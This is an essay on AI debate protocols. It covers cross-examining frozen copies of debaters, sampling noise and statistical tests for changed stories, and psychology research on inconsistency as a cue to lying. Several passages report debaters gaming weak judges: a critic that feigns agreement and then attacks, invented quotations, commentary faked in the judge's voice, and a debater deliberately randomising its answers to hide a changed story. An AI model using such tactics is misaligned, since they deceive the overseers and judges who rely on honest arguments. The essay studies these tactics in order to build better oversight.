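Kenton and colleagues already branch debates from saved text during training, though for a different purpose. For each problem, the software picks a random turn and plays the debate once up to that point. It then samples several versions of that turn, continues the debate from each to a verdict, and updates the model only on that turn. The same method could train a frozen copy's answers by treating each answer as a turn. The software would sample several answers to a question, continue the debate from each, and reward the answers that led to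 better results.

Rewarding the answers is difficult because the judge sees at most one of the ten. Rewarding only that answer would distort the training signal, because the questioner picks the most damaging one. If all ten receive the debater's result, most get credit or blame for a verdict they hardly affected. Rewarding all ten still seems better, because any of them might have been shown and the undeserved credit and blame average out over many debates, although learning is slower.

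A separate reward for agreeing with the other copies would be a mistake, since copies could earn it as easily by telling the same lie as by telling the truth. The software also has to track roles, because one set of weights may play both sides. If Bob questions Alice's copy, the answer should receive Alice's reward, and Bob needs a reward for asking the question.

Updates to the weights cause a different problem: if the model changes between the debate and the questioning, the copy is no longer the debater that made the statement. In Kenton and colleagues' matches between saved versions, later versions of Alice tended to win more often against the same Bob during roughly the first 40% of training. If a copy from a later version disagrees with the statement, the reason could be what the model has learned since.

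The easiest way to question the same version of a debater is to finish before the model's next update. Otherwise the developer has to keep the old weights. For a model with 30 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the weights take up 60 gigabytes per version, while the text of a debate takes up a few kilobytes.

### Language model debates without frozen copies

In an October 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael reviewed the experiments so far and described none that involved questioning copies of debaters. He thought that models were still not very good at debating or judging, and that competitive results would take as much investment as companies put into training on human feedback. This may partly explain why researchers have tested the basic game before its refinements. But they have started to build other protocols that came from theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan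 and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, in what they describe as the first complete test of that protocol.

In one of several experiments that let the judge ask questions, Khan and colleagues tested an interactive debate in which the judge could ask either side for clarification after each round. The judge's questions went into the transcript that both debaters read, so whoever answered knew the whole debate. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion by language models, allowing these questions had little effect on the accuracy of human judges.

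In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the judge could question a single adviser but not the debaters. Across nine sets of questions, judges were still more accurate after a debate than after questioning an adviser who was equally likely to argue for the right or wrong answer. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people could also question the single adviser, but they did not become more accurate.

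In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic agreed or disagreed. The judge asked no questions, because questions had shown no significant effect in early runs. Removing the rebuttals also made no measurable difference, and almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

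These results give reason to doubt that more questions alone will help, but they are weak evidence about frozen copies. A judge who doesn't understand the subject may not know what to ask, whereas an opponent may know exactly which phrase is ambiguous. The model that answered could also tailor its answer to the dispute. A program or a logic puzzle also leaves less room for ambiguity than a sentence about icebergs.

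Carro and colleagues dealt with ambiguity differently, by telling each debater to keep its arguments consistent with one general position on the topic. This was partly to stop the two sides from saying the same thing in different words. Nothing in the debate enforced the instruction. A debater that follows instructions may comply, but one trained only to win would have no reason to.

### Whether the judge uses the answers

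Frozen copies help only if the judge acts on a contradiction, and the 2026 experiments suggest that some judges might not. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's objection as testimony. A judge like that might quote a copy's answer in its verdict without noticing that it contradicts the debater's argument. With only five pairings, this pattern is only a plausible hypothesis.

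In a study another team published in July 2026, a judge accepted an open contradiction. The researchers trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, with a much smaller model as judge. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to say in its first turn that the solution seemed correct and then to attack it fiercely in its last. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, even though both statements were in the transcript. A frozen copy would therefore have added nothing. The proposer needed a turn to point out the contradiction and a judge that would penalise it. The proposer's solutions still kept improving during training, so a badly fooled judge does not always ruin the result.

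The judge also has to know that a quoted answer is genuine. In one of Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments, with a deliberately weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the other debater, and the judge was easily swayed. In the runs without a critic, the model learned to insert commentary in the voice of the judge or an absent opponent, and it did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. A debater could fake a cross-examination in the same way, so the software should insert the copy's answer itself, with a mark that debaters cannot produce. Khan and colleagues did something similar for quotations from a story. A tool marked exact matches as verified, and they instructed the judge to trust only those.

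The same 2026 training runs show where honest use of copies might help. Some critics earned part of the reward by quibbling over a problem's wording, such as whether its numbers should be real or complex. If a copy of the proposer, frozen just after it wrote the solution, says it took the numbers to be real, the debate can move on to whether that reading is reasonable.

### A proposal from competitive debating

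In May 2026, the post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* proposed borrowing rules from American policy debate, a school and college competition between teams of two. After each opening speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes. Later speeches may not contain new arguments, which would stop a critic from saving its attack for the last turn. This is ordinary cross-examination, without frozen copies. On 30 May, the author added a note saying they had just found the 2020 work and should have known about it.

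Former competitive debaters who work on AI safety were sceptical in the replies. They thought human debating was more useful as a warning than as an example to follow, since debaters have learned to speak at about 300 words a minute and to use phrases that judges reward. One also argued that extra roles and rules make a protocol harder to analyse and may weaken the benefit of self-play. That objection applies less to frozen copies, because both sides have the same right to ask questions and one model can argue, ask and answer.

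The author suggested comparing the more elaborate format with a simpler one. For frozen copies, the most informative comparison would use the same debates and questions, with the live opponent answering in half of them and a frozen copy in the other half. Any difference in the judge's accuracy would then come from the freezing, not the extra questions.

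## Telling a changed story from sampling noise

The NEXP proof assumes that an honest debater's copies never disagree, but two frozen copies of an honest language model can give different answers by chance. A judge who treats every mismatch as a sign of dishonesty will sometimes punish the honest side, and a dishonest questioner can search for mismatches to exploit this.

### Why copies of one model disagree

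At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one.

Short verdicts vary fairly little. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked frontier models whether the narrator of a brief account had acted wrongly, and collected 21 answers from each model for each of 240 accounts. All 21 answers agreed for between 175 and 223 of the accounts, depending on the model.

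Longer tasks leave more room for variation. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents examined simulated data to decide whether returns were predictable. Two runs on identical data reached different conclusions 12% of the time with the model Opus, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the main themes in the same 1,000 customer comments. On average, about three quarters of the themes in one answer had no match in another, even after software paired names with similar meanings. With an agent that could look up a saved set of themes, only about a tenth had no match. An honest debater may be able to keep its copies consistent in the same way, by writing down its definitions early enough for all of them to read.

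At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but a hosted model's output can still vary. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several requests together, and the order of addition can depend on how many there are. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test where a Qwen3 model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. There were 80 different texts among the answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the software was changed to add numbers in the same order however many requests it was processing, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, software with a fixed order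 of addition took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this variation, because the seed controls only the random draw, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) found that processing a text alongside 31 others changed a small model's first choice of token at 0.19% of steps, and only where the two leading tokens were almost tied. At that rate, a 50-token answer has about a 9% chance of containing a change, and 500 tokens of private reasoning have about a 61% chance. Many of these changes affect only the wording. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in reasoning models, an early rounding difference can grow into a different line of thought and affect the final answer.

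Rewording a question can also change the answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on carefully checked paraphrases, with random sampling switched off. For up to 23% of questions, a model's usual answer to the paraphrases was right when its answer to the original was wrong, or the reverse. Up to 47% of sets of paraphrases drew conflicting answers. The newest models tested were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, so current models may do better. Every copy should still get the question in exactly the same words.

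The remaining source is pressure from the other party in a conversation. Huang and Zhang replayed the same exchange with and without one line of disagreement from the user. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only about 5 points more often when the user merely doubted the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with an increase of 13 points for the opposite opinion and 22 for doubt. Full counterarguments can have a larger effect, and in *Who Flips?* (2026) they led models to abandon between 17.5% and 97.3% of initially correct answers.

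Pressure affected models much more when they were already undecided. Across ten models, Huang and Zhang found that the two kinds of disagreement moved verdicts about 37 to 40 points more on accounts where the model's 21 answers had been split than on accounts where all 21 had agreed. This matters for cross-examination because a debater will mostly ask about phrases with two plausible readings, where an honest model may also be undecided.

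### Choosing the worst of ten answers

Under the 2020 rules, the questioner may ask about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most damaging. Suppose that 5% of an honest debater's answers are off, perhaps because a copy misreads the question. The chance that ten copies give at least one such answer is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The problem grows if the questioner asks about all four claims in a round, ten times each:

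| Share of honest answers that are off | Chance of at least one in 10 | Chance of at least one in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |

Not every odd answer will contradict something important, so these figures are upper limits on the harm. But the judge cannot tell whether the other nine answers agreed with the one it was shown.

Barnes and colleagues allowed repeated questions so that an honest debater could expose copies that guess. Showing the judge a count of all the answers would preserve that benefit. A count such as "Nine of ten copies said the phrase covers only the ice" takes no more room than a quotation, and it lets the judge see when an answer is an outlier. The software should do the counting so that the questioner cannot leave out any answers.

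### Comparing all the answers

A count from the frozen copies has to be compared with one from the live debater. The live debater normally answers once, but the software can restart it ten times from the same late point in the debate, with a new random seed each time. All twenty copies, ten frozen and ten restarted, get the same question about what "the iceberg" means. The figures below are invented, and nobody appears to have run this test in a published debate experiment.

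| | Only the ice | Ice and air |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copies | 9 | 1 |
| Live debater, restarted | 2 | 8 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the later debate made no difference. Eleven of the twenty answers were "only the ice". If the later debate had no effect, those eleven could have fallen anywhere among the twenty copies, which allows 167,960 equally likely arrangements. Of these, 920 are at least as uneven as the one in the table, counting both directions:

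920 / 167,960 ≈ 0.005.

Chance alone would therefore produce such a result about once in 180 tries. If nine frozen copies and seven live ones had instead said "only the ice", the probability would be about 0.58, and the judge should ignore the difference.

The questioner could still cherry-pick by testing many phrases and reporting only the most uneven result. The simplest correction is to divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With sixteen claims in a debate, the threshold falls to about 0.003. Nine against one still meets it, with a p-value of 0.001, but nine against two no longer does.

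The requests to the frozen copies and the live debater should also go out together, in mixed order. When Huang and Zhang resent identical requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash later, one of their measurements had shifted by 29 points. If a developer questioned the frozen copies one week and the live debater the next, a similar change in the provider's service could look like a changed story.

### Adding a control copy

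A low probability in Fisher's test means that the answers depend on what the debater has read since making its statement. The debater may have changed its story strategically, but it may also have given in to its opponent, drifted in its views as the conversation grew, or corrected a mistake. Huang and Zhang found that when challenged on arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and usually got the right answer when it did. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new work.

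Drift can be large. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after various activities. After ten rounds of debate with another model about ethics and safety, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated views. After only reading long texts on politics, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its political views and Grok 4 changed 27.2%. Nobody argued with the models in the reading task, though some of the texts took a side.

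A third group of copies can help separate strategy from drift. These control copies start from the same frozen state, but are then given later text of about the same length and style that is unrelated to the disputed phrase, such as rounds in which the opponent attacks a different claim. Suppose eight of ten control copies answer "only the ice", compared with two of ten in the live debate. The probability of a gap that large by chance is about 0.02, and the amount of extra text does not explain it. If only three control copies answer "only the ice", drift would account for nearly all of the change.

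This design is also an illustration, but parts of it have precedents. Huang and Zhang used the same transcript without the line of disagreement as a control, and counted only the difference as the effect of pressure. *Framing Matters* (2026) compared how often a model's decisions changed after plain rewording and after the story was told in a different way. Describing events in morally loaded terms changed decisions about 21 points more often than plain rewording did. Making the story more vivid changed them no more often than plain rewording, so without that baseline, ordinary instability would have looked like an effect of vividness.

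Neutral text has a weakness as a control because it removes the pressure of a challenge along with the reason to cheat, so a debater that simply gives in when challenged would still look strategic. It may be better to compare two live debates that differ only in which step the opponent attacks. In the iceberg argument, a debater trying to win would say "only the ice" when the opponent denies that the displacement goes up, and "ice and air" when the opponent denies that the tub overflows. Drift caused by the length of the debate should affect both versions equally. A debater that gives in would instead tend to shift towards the reading that makes its opponent right.

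Even this would not prove intent, since a language model may switch readings by accident. The judge often doesn't need to decide whether the switch was intentional, because an argument that needs two different readings to work fails either way. If the argument works on a single reading, an honest debater whose copies have used different readings can restate it on that one, and should not lose the debate over the slip.

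### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

The counts above depend on first sorting the answers by meaning. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are different strings, but they do not conflict because Queens is part of the city.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gave an influential method for sorting. They sampled ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same cluster if each implied the other. They then calculated the entropy of the clusters, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. With a share *p* of the answers in each cluster, it is

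−Σ *p* log *p*,

which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing.

Measuring entropy alone would not detect a changed story. If ten frozen copies all answer "only the ice" and ten live copies all answer "ice and air", each group has zero entropy. A developer should instead cluster all twenty answers together, then count how many from each group fall into each cluster.

Clustering can separate answers that mean the same thing or merge answers that differ. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it separated "1 October 1998" from "1998", although the difference probably did not matter to the question. More recent work suggests that comparing the answers is the weakest part of such methods. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the tools that researchers commonly borrow for this comparison. Models trained to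 detect implication gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length. General sentence-comparison models gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement that reads the question along with each answer, and it improved existing methods in 120 of 126 tests. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports an audit of 200 pairs that a small implication model had merged, in which 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.

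In a debate, wrongly splitting or merging answers when grouping them by meaning would invent a contradiction or hide one. It may be safer to name the possible readings in advance and have a separate model assign each answer to one of them. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used this approach for moral dilemmas. The tested models wrote their decisions in free text, and another model recorded which of two actions they had chosen, or that they had made no clear commitment. Recording models from two different families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, and never recorded opposite choices.

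For the iceberg, the options would be "only the ice", "ice and air" and "no clear answer". The third option would also reveal a debater that becomes evasive once it is shown which step is under attack. The sorting model should be given the question and the disputed argument, so that it can tell which differences matter, but not which answers came from frozen copies. Fixed options work less well if the debater's interpretation isn't among them.

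### Asking the question both ways

Yes-or-no questions seem to avoid the problem of comparing meanings, but models can prefer one word over the other. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several older models tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

Pressure can strengthen this preference. Huang and Zhang found that after a user confidently asserted the opposite view, Claude Sonnet 4.6's balance between the two words shifted by 26 points towards "no". Suppose frozen copies answer "yes" when asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and live copies under attack answer "no". The live copies may have changed what they mean by the phrase, or they may only have become more inclined to say "no", especially if they also answer "no" when asked whether the phrase leaves the air out. The software should therefore put both versions of the question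 to both groups, using a separate copy for each question.

Reversing the question doesn't catch every bias. Huang also varied the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no", which reversed questions expose easily. Part of it came from the order of the options. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no bias on the reversed questions, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question. When the exact meaning matters, it is probably better to let the model answer freely and have another model classify the answer, with reversed questions as a check.

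### A strategy hidden in the noise

A dishonest debater can exploit a test that allows for chance variation by making its copies vary on purpose, so that a later change in its story looks like sampling noise. If five of ten frozen copies say "only the ice" and eight of ten live copies do, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.35, and the judge has no good reason to suspect that the story changed.

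Requiring the frozen copies to agree, for example by having at least eight of ten give the same reading, would limit this. An honest debater with a 5% rate of odd answers would pass about 99% of the time, while a debater whose copies choose between two readings at random would pass only 11% of the time. To pass reliably, the dishonest debater has to favour one reading, which lets its opponent see which step to attack. The right threshold would depend on how much the model's answers vary when it is honest. Since both debaters usually run on the same model, the developer can measure this variation in debates where the model defends answers known to be true.

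Small shifts are harder to catch. Suppose frozen copies would say "only the ice" 90% of the time and the live debater 80% of the time. With ten answers from each, Fisher's test would detect the difference in only about 1% of debates. Detecting it in 80% of debates would take roughly 200 answers from each. Huang and Zhang point out that even 21 matching answers are compatible with a 13% chance of a different answer each time. For ten matching answers, the figure is 26%.

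A developer can look for small shifts by combining many debates and checking whether the changes tend to help the debater that made them. Suppose 40 answers differ between frozen and live copies, and 30 of the changes help the debater that made them. If changes were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.002. Honest debaters may also drift towards their own side, so the developer should compare the result with the same count from honest debates. A developer could use this test to detect that training has gone wrong, but it would not help the judge of any one debate. The test could also miss a debater that changed its story only when the verdict depended on it, because harmless changes would far outnumber the strategic ones.

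If models were steadier, a changed story would be harder to pass off as sampling noise. GPT-6 Astra changed only 2 of 24,000 verdicts in Huang and Zhang's main test, both after the user asked "Are you sure?" It was less steady on accounts where it had been undecided. When Huang and Zhang started it from the answer it gave less often on these accounts, it changed 16 of 1,100 verdicts after challenges and insults, compared with 1 of 1,100 when the user stated an opinion or added nothing.

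## Inconsistency as a sign of lying in interviews with suspects

Police officers and lawyers commonly treat a contradiction as a sign of lying, and cross-examination in debate relies on a judge doing much the same. Psychologists have tested this assumption in experiments where they know who is lying. Typically, some participants commit a mock crime and deny it, while others do something innocent and describe it truthfully. Liars in these experiments are usually about as consistent as honest people. The large differences appear when an interviewer compares a suspect's story with evidence the suspect doesn't know about.

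### Four kinds of inconsistency

Suppose a suspect claims to have been at lunch with a friend when some money went missing. The story can be inconsistent in four ways:

- Within one statement: the suspect describes a table by the window, and later in the same interview a table at the back.
- Between repeated statements: the suspect describes one table on Monday and the other on Friday.
- Between suspects: the friend, questioned separately, describes a different table.
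- Between statement and evidence: a camera shows the suspect outside the room where the money was.

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 257 results from 52 studies, with about 4,370 participants in all. It measures the gap between liars and honest people with *g*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The last column below converts *g* into the share of people a judge would classify correctly from that kind of inconsistency alone. The conversion is only a rough guide because it assumes equal numbers of liars and honest people, and bell-shaped scores with the same spread in both groups.

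| Kind of inconsistency | *g* | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Within one statement | 0.22 | 54% |
| Between repeated statements | 0.05 | 51% |
| Between suspects | 0.39 | 58% |
| Between statement and evidence | 1.38 | 75% |

*Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* cites an earlier meta-analysis which found that people who judge whether a speaker is lying from the speaker's behaviour are right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

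Within single statements, the difference in consistency between liars and honest people was fragile and came mainly from outright contradictions, which were rare. For repeated statements, the data were nearly ten times more likely if the two groups are equally consistent than if they differ. The estimate for consistency between separate suspects is too uncertain to show whether the groups differ. Only consistency with the evidence showed a large and clear difference.

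### Why liars can be as consistent as honest people

In 1999, the psychologists Granhag and Strömwall proposed an explanation called the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. Liars know that a contradiction could give them away, so they prepare a story and repeat it. Honest people rebuild the event from memory each time someone asks, adding some details and dropping others. An honest account can therefore vary as much as a false one, or more.

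Later interviews with participants supported the first half of this. Liars were more likely than honest people to have planned a strategy, and one of their most common strategies was to stick to the story. Innocent people tend to prepare less, partly because they expect an interviewer to see that they are telling the truth.

In one of Granhag and Strömwall's experiments, participants watched a staged violent incident and described it three times over 11 days. Half told the truth and half covered for the attackers. The researchers found no direct contradictions in the statements they analysed, and both groups repeated and omitted similar proportions of details. Liars added more new details in later interviews than honest participants did. In another experiment, the researchers questioned pairs who had either eaten lunch together or made up the lunch, and there the honest participants added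 more. The honest witnesses in the first experiment had a long time to prepare, which may explain the difference.

Two people who lie together can also agree with each other more than two people who tell the truth. In the early 1990s, Wagenaar and Dalderop sent six pairs of people to a zoo and asked six other pairs to make up a visit. The pairs who made up the visit gave more consistent accounts.

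Research on memory helps explain which kinds of variation should worry a judge. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled an event twice, with different prompts. Details they gave both times were 95% accurate, details they dropped the second time were 93% accurate, and details they mentioned only the second time were 87% accurate. They rarely contradicted themselves, but the contradictory details were only 49% accurate.

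Omissions and late additions are therefore poor grounds for rejecting an account. A contradiction is a better reason to doubt the detail in question, since two conflicting versions cannot both be true. But these were honest people trying to remember, so even a contradiction doesn't show that the speaker is lying.

### Holding back the evidence

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg developed the Strategic Use of Evidence (SUE) technique to exploit a guilty suspect's uncertainty about what evidence the interviewer has. The interviewer studies the evidence beforehand and thinks of innocent explanations for it. At the start of the interview, the interviewer asks the suspect for an open account without mentioning the evidence. Increasingly specific questions about the points the evidence covers follow, and the interviewer reveals the evidence only after the suspect has answered them.

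A guilty suspect can answer an open question by leaving out anything incriminating. A specific question forces the suspect to admit or deny the fact. Suspects who underestimate the evidence often deny something that the interviewer can prove. Innocent suspects have less reason to avoid the topic and tend to say what they did.

Hartwig and colleagues tested this in 2005 with a theft from a video store. Guilty participants took a wallet from a briefcase, while innocent participants moved the briefcase as they looked for a film, so both could have left fingerprints on it. A week later, an interviewer with three pieces of evidence, all suspicious but open to an innocent explanation, accused everyone of the theft. Guilty and innocent suspects gave accounts that fitted the evidence equally well when the interviewer revealed it at the start, but guilty suspects contradicted it significantly more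 than innocent ones when the interviewer held it back.

The following year, the researchers trained 41 Swedish police trainees in the technique and had another 41 interview however they liked. The trained group judged 85.4% of suspects correctly (35 of 41), compared with 56.1% (23 of 41) in the other group. *Training in the Strategic Use of Evidence technique* (Luke, Hartwig and Joseph, 2016) later reported weaker results for serving American officers, whose accuracy was 65% with training and 43% without. Guessing would have achieved 50%, so about a third of that gap comes from the untrained officers scoring below chance. *Scientific Interrogation* (Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experienced officers may be harder to train because they already have their own way of interviewing. This overview strongly recommends the technique, which two of its co-authors,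 Granhag and Hartwig, helped to develop.

In a newer version, the interviewer reveals the evidence in stages. They might first mention "information" that the suspect was in the neighbourhood, and only later say that a camera recorded the suspect entering the house. A guilty suspect may revise the story at each stage to fit what has just come out, contradicting both their earlier statements and the evidence. In a test with 195 participants accused of stealing a book, guilty and innocent suspects differed most with this version. For consistency with the evidence, though, this was mainly because innocent suspects' accounts fitted it unusually well. Guilty suspects' accounts fitted the evidence nearly as well as when the interviewer revealed everything at the start, contrary to the theory's prediction.

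*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that, across studies, guilty suspects contradict the evidence more than innocent ones do, and that guilty suspects do so more when the interviewer reveals the evidence late or gradually rather than early. It also found signs that smaller studies reported larger effects, and it advises considerable caution about the size of some of the differences.

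The technique also needs evidence that is correct and independent of the suspect. If the fingerprints belonged to someone else, an honest suspect who denied touching the briefcase would look inconsistent.

### Questions a prepared story doesn't cover

Interviewers who have no evidence can try asking questions that liars haven't prepared for. In 2009, Vrij and colleagues separately questioned pairs of people about a lunch they had either eaten together or invented. Lying and honest pairs agreed equally well on expected questions, such as what they did in the restaurant. Lying pairs contradicted each other significantly more than honest pairs on unexpected questions, such as who finished eating first. The difference was medium-sized at most by the usual standards of psychology.

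Asking for a drawing can have a similar effect. In an experiment with groups of three adolescents, some groups had met a stranger and others had only imagined the meeting. Adults rated the honest groups as more consistent, but the difference was significant only when the adolescents had to draw where everyone had stood. Leins and colleagues compared people's sketches of a restaurant with what they said about its layout, and found that those who had really been there were more consistent.

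Leins and colleagues then interviewed people who had either carried out tasks in a room or only claimed to have done so. Each person gave two reports, each either in words or as a sketch. The gap in consistency between liars and honest people was larger when they switched from one form to the other. The researchers attributed this to liars having prepared only one description, whereas a person who has seen a room can describe it in many ways.

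Asking suspects to recount events in reverse order also makes a memorised story harder to use. Vrij and colleagues sent participants on a mission during which two interviewers stopped them. The participants told the truth to the friendly interviewer and lied to the hostile one. Each interviewer asked them to describe their route both forwards and backwards. Participants contradicted themselves much more when lying.

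These techniques do not always work. Granhag, Mac Giolla and others interviewed people three times in two sets of experiments published in 2015 and 2016. They expected liars to become inconsistent on the unexpected questions, but the results did not support this. In another experiment, 60 people described their plans in three interviews, some honestly and some to hide a criminal purpose. The two groups repeated, omitted and added details to a very similar extent.

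Asking about obscure details can even hurt honest people more than liars. *Come lie with me*, a thesis on alibis backed by a witness, reports that pairs agreed less on details that had not stood out at the time, and that agreement fell considerably more for honest pairs than for lying pairs. An honest pair may not have noticed who finished eating first, so honest people can also struggle to answer reliably a question that surprises liars.

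A liar may also avoid one kind of inconsistency by accepting another. For example, changing a story to fit new evidence removes a conflict with the evidence but creates one with the earlier story. *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception* therefore recommends that interviewers consider all kinds of inconsistency together.

### How far to trust the effect sizes

Published differences between liars and honest people are probably too large. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to show how publication bias, small experiments and a small number of estimates can inflate them. With 20 liars and 20 honest people, a difference has to reach a *g* of about 0.64 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference is 0.2 and journals publish only significant results, every published result in the expected direction will be more than three times the true difference. This criticism applies to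 the 1.38 for conflicts with evidence, although the true difference could be much smaller and still be useful. It matters less for the finding of little difference in repeated statements, because this bias would normally create a difference rather than hide one.

Even without inflation, most of the differences are of little use for judging one person. Researchers sometimes measure a sign's usefulness by its diagnostic value, which is how many times more common the sign is in one group than in the other. In studies up to 2014, the diagnostic value of consistency as a sign of honesty ranged from 0.5, meaning liars were the more consistent group, to 2. If a suspect is equally likely to be lying or honest, a value of 2 raises the probability of honesty from 50% to only 67%. A properly conducted eyewitness identification has a value of about 15, which would raise a 50% probability to 94%. In a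 few experiments, inconsistency as a sign of lying had values of 4 to 8.4, but these experiments used automated questioning or made participants recount events in reverse.

Most participants were students who faced no real consequences and lied because the experimenter had told them to. Real suspects choose whether to lie and may have much more at stake. These differences matter less for debate, where a developer may also assign one side a false answer.

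Researchers disagree about whether inconsistency is a sign of lying. A survey asked 50 specialists whether each of eight signs distinguishes liars from honest people. The only point on which at least 80% agreed was that liars do not look away more than honest people do. On consistency, no answer got more than about half the votes.

### Courtroom questions that change true answers

The interviewers discussed so far were trying to find out what happened. A lawyer cross-examining a witness is often trying to discredit the testimony, and the questions can lead the witness to change true answers. *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews the research on children, who are especially vulnerable to this. Many questions in court suggest the answer the lawyer wants, and others are hard for anyone to follow, such as "So neither of your brothers weren't there?" In transcripts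 of trials with witnesses aged 5 to 13, 75% of the children changed at least part of their testimony under cross-examination, and some withdrew their allegations altogether.

The transcripts cannot show which answers were true, so Zajac and Hayne ran an experiment. They took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station and interviewed them six weeks later, ending with four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of their interview. A second interviewer then tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong, with questions modelled on court transcripts. If a child had tried on handcuffs and said so, the interviewer might reply that someone had probably told them to say that.

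Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer and a third changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as to fix a wrong one, and their final accuracy was no better than chance. This was also true of the children who had answered every question correctly the first time. Nine- and ten-year-olds did better and were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but they still gave up 43% of their correct answers.

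Forgetting was not the main cause. Children cross-examined within three days did as badly as those cross-examined after eight months. In another experiment, children who only heard the original questions again also became less accurate, but cross-examination lowered accuracy several times as much. When a different adult put the original questions to the cross-examined children a week later, their accuracy returned to its earlier level, so they had apparently remembered what happened and gone along with the questioner.

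Cross-examination can also make adults less accurate. Turtle and Wells showed a film of a staged abduction to adults and to children aged 8 and 12, and questioned them the next day. All three groups were less accurate under cross-examination than under ordinary questioning. The adults' overall accuracy was 61%, close to the 12-year-olds' 65%. The researchers did not publish their questions, so it is unclear how closely the cross-examination resembled one in court.

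Cross-examination might still be worthwhile if it undermined false testimony more than true testimony. Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, studied 149 children, some of whom adults had coached to lie about whether someone had broken a rule. Cross-examination was more effective than repeating the original questions at getting coached children to tell the truth. But it also led uncoached children to retract true reports.

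*The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning* (Zajac, Irvine and colleagues, 2016) compared these two effects directly. Parents and children played computer games together, and half the parents coached their child to claim two activities that had not taken place. The final group was 56 children who said both activities had happened, some truthfully and some not. Under cross-examination, the liars became more accurate and the honest children became less accurate to a corresponding degree, so a changed answer did not reveal who had been lying.

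Preparation may help honest witnesses. In *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, children were 85% accurate when interviewed appropriately and 59% accurate when asked suggestive questions. Those who corrected the interviewer's mistakes resisted the suggestions better. Other research has found that practice with feedback reduces inconsistency.

### What carries over to copies of a debater

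The closest human equivalent to questioning several frozen copies is questioning the members of a group separately. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* notes that every group study of consistency so far has interviewed the members individually. Like the friends with the invented lunch, the copies cannot consult one another once the questions start. But two friends who have to improvise may easily give different answers about who finished eating first, while copies of one model have the same weights and start from the same text, so they will often improvise the same answer. Unexpected questions may therefore catch fewer lying copies than lying friends.

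But the iceberg argument fails even if every copy gives the same definition. This is a better reason to expect cross-examination to work than the belief that liars contradict themselves, which the evidence from humans does not support.

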